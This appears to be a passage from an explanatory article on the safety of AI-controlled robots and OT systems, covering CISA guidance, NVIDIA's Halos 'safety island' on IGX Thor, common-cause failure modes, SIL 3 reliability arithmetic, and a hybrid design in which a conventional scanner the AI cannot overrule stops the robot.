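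SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* quotes Marcus Fowler, head of the security company Darktrace Federal, who says the guidance urges caution about relying primarily on language models for safety decisions. His reasons are that the models are unpredictable and hard to explain. The guidance also emphasises training staff to troubleshoot AI and not rely on it too much. This training matters for any fallback to human control, because operators who can't recognise a wrong AI output won't know when to take over. Unlike the Machinery Regulation, the guidance creates no legal duty to set a limit.

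### NVIDIA's safety island

NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics, announced in June 2026, puts AI computing and safety functions on one module, IGX Thor. The safety functions can run on a "safety island", a part of the module with its own power, clocks and connections, which NVIDIA describes as physically isolated from the main processors. AI applications and safety-critical functions can also run in separate virtual machines. A separate safety microcontroller receives reports of hardware errors. NVIDIA's partners for this microcontroller include Infineon and Texas Instruments.

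NVIDIA argues that conventional safety equipment suits structured spaces, but robots are now starting to work outside safety cages, among people. A basic laser scanner can detect an obstacle but can't tell a person from a pallet, so a robot that relies on it has to stop for both. NVIDIA offers software that uses cameras around the building to detect what the robot's own sensors miss, which should allow robots to work efficiently near people. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is using NVIDIA's platform in its system for detecting people.

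The company also cites its long experience with self-driving cars, including over seven million lines of safety-assessed code and outside assessments by two German testing companies. This experience is useful, but the Therac-25 accidents showed that software that is safe in one machine can be dangerous in another. A warehouse robot may meet people crouching behind shelves or carrying large boxes, which a car rarely does.

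The main objection to putting both on one platform is common-cause failure. How far the island answers it depends on the fault:

| Fault | Does the safety island help? |
|---|---|
| The AI software crashes | Yes, the island can stop the robot |
| The main processor's clock or power supply fails | Yes, the island has its own |
| Heat or an impact destroys the module | Perhaps not, because both parts are on it |
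| The AI fails to recognise a person | Only if the island has another way to detect people |
| Somebody enters too short a stopping distance | No, because the island enforces the wrong distance |

NVIDIA describes the island as capable of SIL 3, a safety integrity level in IEC 61508. For a function that operates continuously, this means less than one dangerous failure every ten million hours, or about 1,100 years. If a robot passes people 1,000 times a month and its AI fails to detect one person in 10,000, it will miss somebody about once every ten months. If the island relies on the AI to report people, the island's reliability barely changes that figure.

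Cameras around the building would help if they detect people the robot misses. They would help much less if they use a similar AI model with the same weakness, for instance failing to detect people in unusual protective clothing. Customers can test this because NVIDIA has released the software for the external cameras as open source. However, NVIDIA provides its note on using the platform for safety only under a non-disclosure agreement, which makes the whole design harder to criticize independently.

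A robot could use both approaches. The AI could control its speed at a distance, where recognising people lets the robot keep working. A conventional scanner with its own connection to the brakes would stop the robot whenever anything came within half a metre. The robot would still stop for a nearby pallet, but the AI could not overrule the scanner. Someone would still have to set a speed limit so that the robot was moving slowly enough at half a metre to stop in time.
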